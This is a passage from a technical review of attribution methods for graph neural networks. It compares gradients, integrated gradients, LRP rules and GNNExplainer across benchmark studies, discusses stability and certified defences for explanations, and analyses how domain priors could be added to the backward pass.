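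In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) checked whether an attribution finds a feature that a GNN has probably learned to use. They added a feature that matched membership of one class for 95% of the nodes, retrained the network and averaged integrated gradients over ten nodes of that class. The added feature ranked first in 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and in the top three in the other two. They acknowledge that counting frequencies would have found the feature without any network, because it was common in the class by design.

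Sahoo and Mishra also trained each architecture five times from different random starting weights and compared the 20 most important features per class. The overlap was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora but only 0.11 for a graph attention network on CiteSeer, another citation network. The trained models may really have used different features, or unimportant weights may have distorted their attributions. Deleting each model's unimportant weights and recomputing the attributions would help distinguish these causes.

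## What experiments on graphs have measured

Sahoo and Mishra knew the right answer in their experiment because they had planted the feature. Higgins and colleagues used the same idea in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, a 2026 study of breast-cancer data. They compared the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and GNNExplainer by how much of the attribution fell on the nodes that determine the label. This comparison tests accuracy but cannot measure stability, because the graphs never change.

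### Planted signals in small graphs

For each of four tasks, Higgins and colleagues generated 300 graphs with one feature per node. Nodes without a signal had random values with a standard deviation of 0.3. Signal nodes had values of larger magnitude, positive in one class and negative in the other. In the hub task, for example, the central node had a value near 0.8 or −0.8 and its neighbours had values near 2 or −2. The network had three layers with sum aggregation, average pooling and a linear classifier, and it classified every test graph correctly.

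The table shows the average share of the absolute attribution that fell on the signal nodes in 20 test graphs.

| Signal | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LRP-epsilon | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle (1 of 8 nodes) | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Hub (a node and its neighbours, of 10) | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Pathway (5 connected nodes of 12) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Cascade (5 of 12, growing along a chain) | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

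An attribution that gave every node the same value would put 5/12 (0.42) of its total on a pathway or cascade. The gradient and GNNExplainer did only slightly better.

Higgins and colleagues recommend the gradient for signals in a single node, because its largest value fell on the right node in every needle graph, compared with 70% of graphs for integrated gradients and LRP. But 73% of the gradient's total fell on the seven nodes that had no effect on the label, so it is better at identifying the needle than at showing how little the other nodes matter.

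Integrated gradients and LRP differ by at most 0.01 in every row. This is expected in theory because both are close to gradient times input in a ReLU network when ε and the effect of the biases are small. The table is therefore mainly a comparison of reaction with contribution, and gives little evidence about how gradients differ from decompositions. The two methods differ more when only positive attributions are counted, with integrated gradients putting 0.90 on the signal nodes in the pathway task and LRP putting 0.72.

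The design also favours any method that multiplies by the input, because the signal nodes have the largest features. If the hub has four neighbours, the absolute feature values of these five signal nodes add up to about 8.8, and those of the five noise nodes add up to about 1.2. Using each feature's absolute value as its attribution, without any network, would then put 88% of the attribution on the signal nodes. A score of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence that a method follows the network's computation. Including gradient times input and the raw feature values in the comparison would have helped to separate the effect of feature size from that of the network's computation.

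### The choice of LRP rule

Higgins and colleagues also compared four LRP rules on the same trained network within each task. The values are again shares of the absolute attribution on signal nodes.

| Signal | LRP-epsilon | LRP-gamma | Alpha-beta | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Hub | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Pathway | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Cascade | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

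The LRP-epsilon results differ from those in the first comparison, most of all for the needle, where the share fell from 0.65 to 0.16. The needle network was evidently a different one, since it classified only 80% of the test graphs correctly. The two tables are therefore not directly comparable.

LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma did best on the three larger signals. Z-plus probably did poorly because the study's version of the rule replaces negative features with zero, and in one of the two classes all the signal nodes have negative features. In those graphs, z-plus can only give relevance to noise nodes. If about 60% of the test graphs belonged to the positive class and z-plus was nearly perfect on them, its average share would be just under 0.6, as observed. If this explanation is right, the result would be little evidence of how z-plus performs on graphs whose features are never negative, such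 as word counts or atom codes.

### A different ranking on breast-cancer data

For the real data, Higgins and colleagues used gene activity in 1,222 tissue samples, 1,109 from tumours and 113 from normal tissue. Each node was a protein, and the edges were the 100,000 most reliable interactions in a public database. A network with the same architecture separated tumours from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 89.7%.

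Nobody knows the correct attributions for such a network, so the study tested whether attribution concentrates around four genes with a known role in breast cancer: BRCA1, ESR1, MYC and TP53. Enrichment is the average attribution of a gene and its direct neighbours, divided by the average for all other genes. The AUC is the probability that a random gene from this neighbourhood ranks above a random gene outside it, so a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

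| Method | Enrichment | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.0–2.8 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.4–11.2 | 0.26–0.29 |
| LRP-epsilon | 0.6–2.9 | 0.37–0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1–0.3 | 0.35–0.36 |

Integrated gradients and LRP were almost tied on the planted signals but differ widely here. Integrated gradients have the highest enrichment but the lowest AUC. This can happen if a few genes near the hubs have very large attributions while most other genes near the hubs rank below the genes elsewhere. Only the gradient ranked the neighbourhoods better than chance. LRP's lowest enrichment was 0.64, for BRCA1, so its average attribution near that gene was smaller than in the rest of the network.

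Integrated gradients assigned exactly zero to all four genes and the largest values to their direct neighbours. LRP showed a similar but weaker pattern. Higgins and colleagues interpret this as a typical signature of disease hubs, whose signal lies in their surroundings. However, both methods also assign zero to any feature whose value is zero, so the activity of these genes may instead be missing from the input or recorded as zero. The gradient was clearly above zero at ESR1 and TP53, which is consistent with this explanation.

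A protein's degree is another confound. The study scored every protein as a possible hub by comparing the attribution within two steps of it with the attribution farther away. Under integrated gradients, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the protein's degree. Degree explained about 20% of the variance in the score under integrated gradients, but less than 0.1% under the gradient and LRP.

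### The 2020 benchmark: stable accuracy

Most of the evidence on stability is older. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark from Google, compared CAM, Grad-CAM, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and attention weights on four architectures. Its version of Grad-CAM multiplies each node's gradient by that node's hidden values without averaging the gradients, so it is closer to HiResCAM than to standard Grad-CAM.

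In the main tasks, a network predicted whether a molecule contains a certain group, such as a benzene ring, or a combination of groups, so the correct attribution covers the atoms of those groups. CAM and integrated gradients found these atoms most accurately, and their advantage was statistically significant in 90% of the pairwise comparisons.

To test stability, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues took 40 molecules from each of four tasks and made ten altered versions of each molecule, 1,600 in total. The alterations left the correct atoms and the predicted class unchanged. The average change in attribution accuracy was close to zero for all methods. CAM's accuracy varied the least, and the difference was significant in 72% of the comparisons.

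This measures the stability of the accuracy, which can stay constant while the attribution changes. Suppose a molecule has two correct atoms with attributions of 10 and 1, and all other atoms have 0. If an alteration swaps the two values, the attributions change by a total of 18, but both correct atoms still rank above all others, so the accuracy remains perfect.

The benchmark did not include LRP. Kakkad and colleagues count CAM as a decomposition, but its stability may not extend to other decompositions such as LRP. Some of that stability may come from the mixing of information in the last layer, which LRP would undo by passing the relevance back to the input.

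Integrated gradients had an advantage in the benchmark that they rarely have elsewhere. For the baseline, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used molecules with every atom and bond set to an unspecified type, and they added such molecules to the training data with random labels. This trained the networks to make uncertain predictions for the baseline, whereas an ordinary network may make a confident one.

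The attributions became less accurate late in training even when the networks did not overfit, so a comparison of two methods should use the same trained network.

### Gradients against integrated gradients

Agarwal and colleagues bounded the gradient's instability and also measured it. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature with a probability of 0.1, and rewired edges with a small probability. They kept the top quarter of the features or edges as the explanation and measured the normalised distance between the explanations before and after the change, so a smaller distance means a more stable explanation. The random baseline ranks the features at random each time.

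| Task | Random features | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.386 | 0.222 | 0.254 |
| Recidivism | 0.403 | 0.285 | 0.226 |
| Credit default | 0.426 | 0.333 | 0.140 |
| Cora | 0.181 | 0.154 | 0.894 |
| PubMed | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.855 |
| CiteSeer | 0.180 | 0.142 | 0.896 |
| ogbn-mag | 0.373 | 0.312 | 0.368 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.375 | 0.359 | 0.372 |
| Cora, predicting links | 0.375 | 0.310 | 0.747 |
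| Mutagenic molecules | 0.492 | 0.363 | 0.473 |

The gradient was more stable than integrated gradients in eight of the ten tasks. On the credit-default graph, however, integrated gradients were more than twice as stable as the gradient.

Two independent random selections of a quarter of the features disagree, on average, on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of all features, close to the random baseline's result on several tasks. On ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network, the gradient and integrated gradients were hardly more consistent than random choices.

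On Cora, integrated gradients changed much more than random choices did, probably because of the noise. In the earlier example of a paper with 20 of the 1,433 words, the noise makes about 141 zeros nonzero, which is a large perturbation for such data. Integrated gradients can then give each of these entries a nonzero attribution, where before it was zero. The noise affects gradient times input and LRP-0 in the same way, but not the plain gradient.

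Agarwal and colleagues also measured faithfulness by keeping only the features or edges that an explanation selects and recording how much the predictions changed, with a smaller change meaning a more faithful explanation. On the credit-default graph, the change was 0.092 for the gradient, 0.147 for integrated gradients and only 0.020 for edges chosen at random. Integrated gradients were therefore less faithful than the gradient on this graph, although they were more stable. Random edges changed the predictions less than both gradient methods did in six of the nine tasks that included them, which suggests that this measure of faithfulness is weak. One reason may be that deleting a few of a node's edges often has little effect on its prediction.

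The study did not include a decomposition. Agarwal and colleagues mention GNN-LRP as one of the methods that their framework could evaluate.

### LRP against gradients on changing graphs

Xie, Liu and Shen (2022), in *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation*, compared the stability of LRP and gradients directly. Their network processes a series of snapshots of a graph, such as a road network at different times. For each snapshot, a two-layer GCN computes the node vectors. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then combines each vector with the node's state from the previous snapshot:

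new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

The candidate is computed from the new vector and the old state, and the gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry. LRP divides the relevance of the new state between the old state and the candidate in proportion to the values they contribute. If the old state contributes 0.6 and the candidate 0.2, three quarters of the relevance goes directly to the old state and from there to earlier snapshots. The gate receives no relevance, even though it determines how much of the past the network keeps.

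To test stability, Xie and colleagues added 20% more edges at random and measured how much the attributions changed. The results for a traffic network and a Facebook network follow, and lower values are better.

| Dataset | Gradient | Gradient times input | LRP-epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeMS08 (traffic) | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.160 |
| Facebook | 0.130 | 0.151 | 0.149 |

The plain gradient was the most stable on both. Xie and colleagues describe LRP as more stable than gradient times input, but this is true only of the Facebook network. These two methods differ by 0.003 and 0.002, in opposite directions and without error margins, so they are best treated as tied.

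Theory also predicts a near tie, because with ε as small as 0.0001, LRP-epsilon is almost the same as gradient times input, although the GRU's gates add some difference. The study also adds ε without the usual sign factor. If a neuron's inputs sum to slightly less than zero, adding ε moves the denominator closer to zero and can make the shares larger.

The stability test adds 68 edges to the 340 in PeMS08, and each new edge creates walks that any attribution should reflect. Xie and colleagues do not report whether the model's predictions stayed the same. If the predictions changed, some of the change in the attributions that the test measures as instability may be correct.

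### Coverage under the name of stability

*GOAt* defines "stability" as the share of graphs in a dataset that are explained by the k most common explanation subgraphs. The measure involves no perturbation. If one subgraph explains six of ten graphs and another explains three, the top two have a coverage of 90%.

In one synthetic dataset, every graph of one class contains a "house" of five nodes. Three different explanations from *GOAt* covered all graphs of that class. The competing methods, which included the decomposition DEGREE but neither a plain gradient nor LRP, had much lower coverage.

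High coverage is desirable if all graphs of a class share a motif, but a method that returned the same subgraph for every graph would reach 100% coverage with a single explanation. A method with high coverage can still be unstable, because a small change to a graph could switch its explanation from one common subgraph to another.

### Attacks and a certified defence

An attacker looks for the worst case rather than the typical behaviour that random changes measure. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an attack from 2024 that changes a few edges so that the prediction stays correct but the explanation becomes very different. The attacker keeps every edge in the original explanation, because users would easily notice if one were deleted. The change in the explanation therefore cannot result from losing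 those edges.

In a test of XGNNCert, a new defence, the attacker could change two edges per graph. Depending on the dataset, 0% to 7% of the explanation's edges changed with XGNNCert, compared with 48% to 84% with V-InfoR, an earlier defence without guarantees.

XGNNCert limits how much influence a single edge can have:

1. A hash function assigns every possible edge to one of T groups, by default 70. Each group gives one subgraph, which contains the real edges of that group.
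2. The method adds artificial edges to each subgraph. They are all the possible edges from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not they exist in the real graph.
3. The GNN classifies each subgraph, and the majority determines the prediction.
4. An explanation method scores the edges of every subgraph that agrees with the majority. An edge gets a vote from a subgraph if its score is among the top 30% there, and the real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

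The artificial edges do not depend on the real graph, so an attacker who adds or deletes one edge changes only one subgraph. That subgraph's vote can move from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If 40 subgraphs vote for one class and 25 for the next, the lead is 15, and the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same when up to seven edges change. The same argument applies to the votes for edges. For one synthetic dataset, Li and colleagues guarantee that at least two of the five correct edges remain in the explanation after any attack that changes up to 6.2 edges on average.

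To provide this guarantee, the method needs up to 70 explanations instead of one. Without an attack, the accuracy of the explanations fell from 0.74 to 0.73 on that dataset and from 0.55 to 0.47 on molecules with benzene rings. More fundamentally, the explanation describes a vote over partly artificial graphs rather than the original network's prediction for the real graph. The result can also depend on how the nodes are numbered, because the hash function uses these numbers.

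Li and colleagues tested XGNNCert with three methods that learn which edges matter, but not with any gradient or decomposition method. They left out GNNExplainer because its explanations differ from run to run on the same graph. In principle, XGNNCert works with any method that scores each edge, so it could also use edge gradients or the relevance that LRP passes along each edge. This would be useful for decompositions, because bounded shares offer little protection against changes to edges.

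### How directly the studies compare the two families

| Study | Gradient methods | Decompositions | What it measured after changing the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | Gradient, integrated gradients | LRP with four rules | Nothing |
| Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues | Five, including Grad-CAM | CAM, if counted as one | Accuracy of the attribution |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Gradient, integrated gradients | None | Selected features or edges |
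| Xie and colleagues | Gradient, gradient times input | LRP-epsilon | Attributions |
| *GOAt* | None | *GOAt*, DEGREE | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues | None | None | Edges in the explanation |

Only Xie and colleagues measured how much both gradient and LRP attributions change, and their LRP rule was almost the same as gradient times input. None of these studies measured the stability of LRP-gamma or z-plus, the rules that should have an advantage according to the argument from bounded shares, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute that argument.

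Combining the studies does not fill the gap, because their networks, perturbations and measures all differ. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023) criticise the field for this in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, noting that papers often introduce their own benchmarks or metrics and that several earlier comparisons used only one architecture. They compare ten explanation methods across eight architectures and six datasets.

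Even with a shared benchmark, the result would depend on the size of the perturbation. In the cancellation example of the stability section, a neuron's output is 0.1, and it switches off if q's second feature rises by more than 0.1. Adding Gaussian noise to that feature changes the attributions by the following average amounts:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the neuron switches off | Gradient | Gradient times input | z-plus |
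|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Almost 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 1.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

With the weakest noise, the gradient is the most stable, and z-plus has no advantage over gradient times input. With the strongest noise, gradient times input changes more than five times as much as z-plus. A useful experiment would therefore compare gradient times input with LRP-gamma and z-plus on the same trained GNN, at several noise levels, and report how many neurons switch at each level. It would also need to test changes to edges separately.

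## Putting structural knowledge into the backward pass

The methods described so far use only the trained network and its input graph. Users often have additional structural knowledge, such as which proteins interact or which atoms form a functional group. They can build this prior into the input graph, a training penalty, or the backward pass of a trained model. Changing the graph or adding a penalty produces a different model, which may make different predictions, while changing the backward pass affects only the explanation.

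### A protein network as the model's graph

Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks*, trained a GNN to predict whether a patient's breast cancer would spread to distant parts of the body within five years. In their data, the cancer had spread this way in 393 of 969 patients. Each node is a gene, its feature is the gene's activity in the patient's tumour, and an edge joins two genes if a database records an interaction between their proteins. All patients share one graph and differ only in the features.

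Each layer of this network applies a polynomial of the graph Laplacian, which is the diagonal matrix of node degrees minus the adjacency matrix. With a polynomial of order 3, a single layer collects information from up to three steps away. For the backward pass, Chereda and colleagues multiply out the polynomial into a single matrix of weights between genes, then apply the z-plus rule as in an ordinary layer. This gives every gene a relevance for every patient, and each patient's most relevant genes form a subnetwork specific to that patient. They report that these subnetworks largely agreed with clinical knowledge and also pointed to possible new drug targets.

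The prior limits which genes such an explanation can include. Of the 12,179 genes in the data, 5,011 were not in the protein network, and another 280 were in small separate pieces of it that the model could not use. These genes, 43% of the total, could not receive any relevance, however closely they were related to metastasis. The z-plus rule also cannot show that a gene counted against the prediction.

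Agreement with clinical knowledge is also weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers study well-known cancer genes more than others, so databases contain more interactions for them. In *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026) warn that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still emphasise hubs and heavily studied proteins instead of a disease's mechanism.

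Scientists in other fields use priors in the same way. For example, *Anatomical-connectivity-guided functional connectivity reveals task-relevant pathways during proactive task-switching* (2026) uses the brain's anatomical connections as the graph of a recurrent GNN, then applies integrated gradients.

### Importance that comes from the wiring

Some models build the prior into the network itself, with one neuron for each gene or pathway and connections only where biologists have recorded a relation. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021) introduced one such model, P-NET. It scores its neurons with DeepLIFT, a backward method that takes the difference between the output and its value for a reference input, and divides it among the neurons. The scores could partly reflect the wiring, since *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable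 deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (2020) found that the uneven connections of biological networks affect the importance of neurons regardless of the training data.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, measured this effect in P-NET, which predicts metastasis from the genomic data of 1,013 patients with prostate cancer. In one control, they made every input feature a perfect predictor of the label. All genes were then equally informative, but some neurons still had much higher scores than others, and the pattern was the same in repeated training runs. In the other control, they shuffled the labels, so the network could learn nothing that held for new patients. The scores were again reproducible, were about as large as those from the real labels, and had a correlation of 0.48 with them.

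P-NET corrects its scores for the number of connections each neuron has, but the scores still depend on properties of the whole network, such as how many other neurons can reach a given one. Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore compare each real score with the score from shuffled labels and interpret the difference. This difference remained high for the androgen receptor gene, which has a central role in prostate cancer, but fell below zero for TP53, a gene with many functions.

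They also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The raw scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.83 between types, and the corrected scores at −0.02 to 0.47. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that the correction makes the scores more specific to each cancer. This is plausible, but subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations. The corrected score also no longer measures contribution. TP53 has a negative value because it scores even higher in networks trained on shuffled labels, not because the trained network ignores it.

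Such controls are rare. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 similar models and found one that had been trained repeatedly and another that had been compared with networks trained on shuffled labels.

### A penalty during training

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, leave the model's architecture unchanged and add a penalty on its attributions to the training objective:

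prediction error + λ × Ω(attributions)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For genes, they use

Ω = Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)² = φ̄ᵀ L φ̄

where φ̄ᵢ is the average size of gene i's attribution over all samples, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between genes i and j, and L is the Laplacian of the gene network. The sum counts each pair once. The penalty is large when connected genes differ in importance. For the path graph's attributions of 2, 0 and 4, it would be (2 − 0)² + (0 − 4)² = 20, while attributions of 2, 2 and 2 would bring it to 0. Training would therefore push the network to make more use of B's feature.

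Training needs new attributions at every step, and computing them with integrated gradients would make each step far too slow. Erion and colleagues use expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over baselines from the training data. Each step can sample just a few baselines, and one point on the line from each baseline to the input, because the sampling errors average out over training.

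They tested the penalty on predicting how strongly a drug affects a leukaemia patient's cancer cells, given the activity of the patient's genes. The data had 30,816 samples from 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test set. The model was an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, so only the penalty used the gene network. Each test accuracy comparison reported below with a p-value uses ten training runs per model.

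| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalty with the gene network, against no penalty | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Penalty with a randomised network, against no penalty | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |
| Penalty with the gene network on plain gradients, against no penalty | Not significantly better |
| Penalty with the gene network, against a graph convolutional network | Better (p = 0.004) |

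The result with the randomised network suggests that the biological content of the prior helped, not just the penalty itself. A direct comparison between the real and the randomised network would be stronger evidence, since a significant and a non-significant result can differ by chance. Placing the connections anywhere also destroyed the hubs, so the benefit may come from knowing which genes are hubs rather than which genes interact. In the last comparison, the graph convolutional network had only one graph layer because a second did not fit into memory.

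Saturation may explain why the penalty on plain gradients had less effect. For example, in the earlier infection network with two sick neighbours, both gradients are 0, so penalising the use of one neighbour through its gradient would have no effect.

The penalised model's attributions also matched more known biological pathways. Erion and colleagues say this is expected, because the penalty spreads credit among related genes. The match therefore does not independently confirm the explanation.

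Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, used a second network to predict how important each gene should be. Its inputs are facts about the gene, such as whether it regulates others and how strongly it is connected in a gene network. The penalty is the distance between the main model's attributions and the predicted importance. As a control, they replaced the facts with random noise. The table gives squared prediction errors, so lower is better.

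| Task | No prior | Noise as prior | Facts as prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid-β level, a marker of Alzheimer's disease | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Response to a leukaemia drug | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The facts gave the lowest error in both tasks, and noise made little difference. But the standard errors are 0.13–0.15 in the first row and 0.07–0.11 in the second, so the improvements are uncertain.

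Neither experiment applies a penalty to a GNN. GNES, a 2021 framework that Xiong and colleagues describe, penalises a GNN's gradient, Grad-CAM or LRP attributions.

An attribution of a penalised model can be fully faithful, because the penalty builds the knowledge into the model and leaves the attribution rules unchanged. But the penalty can reduce accuracy. When Erion and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85. A penalty also cannot help a user explain a model that is already in use.

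### Weighting the contributions

A prior enters the backward pass of a fixed model if each contribution aⱼwⱼₖ is multiplied by a prior weight pⱼₖ before the neuron divides its relevance:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (pⱼₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ pᵢₖ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

The denominator renormalises the shares, so relevance is still conserved. In the first layer of the path graph, node B's neuron has contributions of 1, 0 and 2 from A, B and C, and a relevance of 3. If the user believes that messages from C are half as credible as the others and sets the prior weights to 1, 1 and 0.5, the weighted contributions are 1, 0 and 1. Rescaling them to a total of 3 gives 1.5, 0 and 1.5. These steered shares are less faithful than the original ones because the network has not changed, and removing C would still lower the neuron's value by 2, while removing A would lower it by 1.

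This rule is a proposal. No published method seems to apply it to GNNs with weights from domain knowledge, so we know its properties from its arithmetic. Its form is not new. LRP-gamma is the same rule with a weight of 1 + γ for positive contributions and 1 for negative ones, and z-plus uses 1 and 0. But those weights depend on the sign of a contribution, not on which node the user expects to matter.

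The prior's effect grows quickly with its strength. If the edge from C to B has prior weight p in both layers of the path graph and all other edges have weight 1, the relevances are

A: 6/(1 + 2p)  B: 0  C: 12p/(1 + 2p)

With p = 1, this gives the original 2, 0 and 4. At p = 0.5, A and C are tied at 3. Below that, A ranks first, although C's feature contributes twice as much to the score as A's. At p = 0, A receives the whole score of 6.

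Node B's feature receives 0 for every p, because its contribution is 0 and stays 0 under any weight. The prior also has no effect where a neuron has only one contribution. For example, C's first-layer value comes entirely from C's feature, so all of its relevance returns to C, whatever positive weight the user gives the self-loop. Multiplying all of a neuron's contributions by the same number also changes nothing, since only the ratios between the weights matter.

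The rule can reverse the signs of attributions when some contributions are negative. In the cancellation example of the stability section, neighbours p and q contribute 1 and −0.9 to an output of 0.1. If the user halves the weight of neighbour p, the weighted contributions add up to 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Dividing by this negative sum reverses both signs, so neighbour q receives 0.225 and neighbour p receives −0.125, as if p had lowered the output when it was the only neighbour that raised it.

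LRP-gamma can fail in the same way, because its limit on the size of the shares depends on the positive contributions outweighing the negative ones, which a prior can change. Z-plus avoids this problem as long as at least one positive contribution keeps a positive weight, because its shares are never negative and still add up to the neuron's relevance.

### Leaving relevance unassigned

A simple way to avoid these reversals is to skip the renormalisation. The denominator remains the original sum zₖ, and whatever the prior removes goes to no node:

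Rⱼ = Σₖ pⱼₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ

If no weight exceeds 1, the prior cannot make any share larger. The signs stay the same, and any limit on the size of the shares still holds. The next table compares the two versions for the path graph.

| Prior weight of the edge C→B | Renormalised? | A | B | C | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no difference | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
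| 0.5 | No | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | Yes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Without renormalisation, A keeps its correct contribution of 2, and the last column shows how much relevance the prior has removed. C's relevance still understates its contribution, but A's relevance does not increase as a result.

The result in the last row is the subgraph relevance of A and B, which equals the network's score without C. With renormalisation, the same prior gives A a relevance of 6, which does not correspond to any removal in this network.

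In the closest implemented method, Xiong and colleagues drop the relevance that leaves a chosen subgraph, or discount it by a factor α, without renormalising. Their code computes every layer's output as usual, but multiplies the gradient by 1 at nodes inside the subgraph and by α at all others. Replacing these two numbers with a separate weight for each node would put a graded prior into the same backward pass. They did not test this, and they built their subgraphs node by node from the relevances rather than from domain knowledge.

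Weights also compound with depth. If a walk stays at a node with weight 0.5 through all four layers of a network, its relevance could fall to 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of its unweighted value. A user who wants to express moderate doubt about a node could apply the weight in one layer only.

### Other ways to guide the explanation of a fixed model

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) extends the LRP backward pass to concepts that the network has learned, rather than to outside knowledge. Most methods that use outside knowledge work without a backward pass.

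In *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths*, Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues (2023) take random walks through a knowledge graph whose nodes are the model's features. At each node, they shuffle that feature's values across the samples, continuing the walk until enough predictions change. They consider a feature important if it often appears on short walks that reach this threshold.

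They tested this on artificial networks in which two connected features determined the label, so the prior was correct. The knowledge graph helped when walks were short, and the unguided version needed walks about three times as long to find the two features. With long walks, however, the explanations were clearly worse with the correct prior than without it, because the guided walks kept returning to the same well-connected nodes.

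In an application to breast cancer, only 118 of 10,000 guided walks changed enough predictions. The top-ranked gene, LAT, had an AUC of 0.49 when used alone to distinguish one subtype from the others, which is no better than chance. The explanation could still be right, since LAT may matter in combination with other genes, but 118 walks are a weak basis for ranking 8,469 genes.

*Stratified GNN Explanations through Sufficient Expansion* (Ji, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses domain knowledge only to define groups of nodes, such as the building blocks of a porous material. A trained explainer then selects important groups and links between groups. It evaluates a selection by expanding each group into all of its atoms and bonds and running the original GNN on the result, so the GNN's output determines which groups and links matter.

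LRP can use groups similarly, with less computation, by summing the relevances of all atoms in a functional group after an ordinary backward pass. This doesn't change how the pass distributes relevance and requires no prior weights, so it is the safest use of structural knowledge when the user mainly wants readability.

*Combining Symbolic and Sub-symbolic Methods for explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Himmelhuber, 2024) compares ways of combining GNN explanations with rules and formal knowledge. One of Himmelhuber's methods, SUBGREX, produces explanations that suit the user's context and refer to parts of the graph, but she judges that it lacks fidelity to the model. She rates another of her methods, OntExplainer, as achieving all three, so adding knowledge can reduce fidelity but does not have to.

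### Does the explanation only repeat the prior?

The main objection to steering the backward pass is that the explanation may describe the user's beliefs instead of the model. Suppose A and C contribute 1 and 2 to a neuron in one network, and 2 and 1 in another. With a relevance of 3 and prior weights of 1 and 0.01, the renormalised shares are 2.94 and 0.06 for the first network and 2.99 and 0.01 for the second, so a user could not tell the two networks apart from their explanations.

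Altering the backward pass can weaken an attribution's connection to the model even without a prior, as the earlier randomisation tests of guided backpropagation showed. A prior adds the danger that the attribution looks right even when it doesn't reflect the model. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness. Steering attributions towards what experts believe raises plausibility by construction, so it removes a sign that would otherwise warn experts when a model relies on the wrong cue.

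Putting structural knowledge into the backward pass also makes a common test unreliable. *An interpretable physics-informed graph neural network for forecasting longitudinal tau progression* (2026) predicts the spread of a protein in Alzheimer's disease. The correct attributions are unknown, so the study checks whether integrated gradients highlight brain regions already known to be important. If the backward pass had favoured these regions, the explanation would have passed this check even if the model made little use of them.

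One reply is that a multiplicative prior cannot give relevance to an input that contributes nothing, as B's feature shows. This is true but offers little protection in a trained network, because almost every nonzero input contributes a little, and a strong prior can turn a tiny contribution into most of the relevance.

A better reply is that every decomposition relies on a convention, because the model does not fully determine how to divide its score. With maximum aggregation and two equally sick neighbours, for example, any split adds up to the score. A doctor who knows that one of them was abroad could assign all the relevance to the other without contradicting the network's output. This argument supports using a prior to choose among equally faithful explanations, but it does not justify the steered result for node B, where the contributions of 1, 0 and 2 leave no such choice.

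Finally, a user may ask a narrower question, such as how much of a predicted infection came through known contacts. Because the question covers only those contacts, restricting relevance to them does not distort the answer, provided that the user leaves the remaining relevance unassigned and reports its size.

### Checks against a misleading prior

A **shuffled prior** tests whether the content of the prior matters. The user assigns the same weights to random nodes or edges and repeats this many times. Suppose the weight of 0.5 in the path graph moves from the edge C→B to the edge A→B. With renormalisation, the relevances of A, B and C become 1.2, 0 and 4.8, compared with 3, 0 and 3 under the original prior. Removing A lowers the score by 2 and removing C lowers it by 4, so the shuffled prior gives relevances closer to the true effects and correctly ranks C above A. The original prior would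 therefore fail this check. On a real graph, the shuffling should preserve every node's degree, so that a prior cannot pass merely by favouring hubs.

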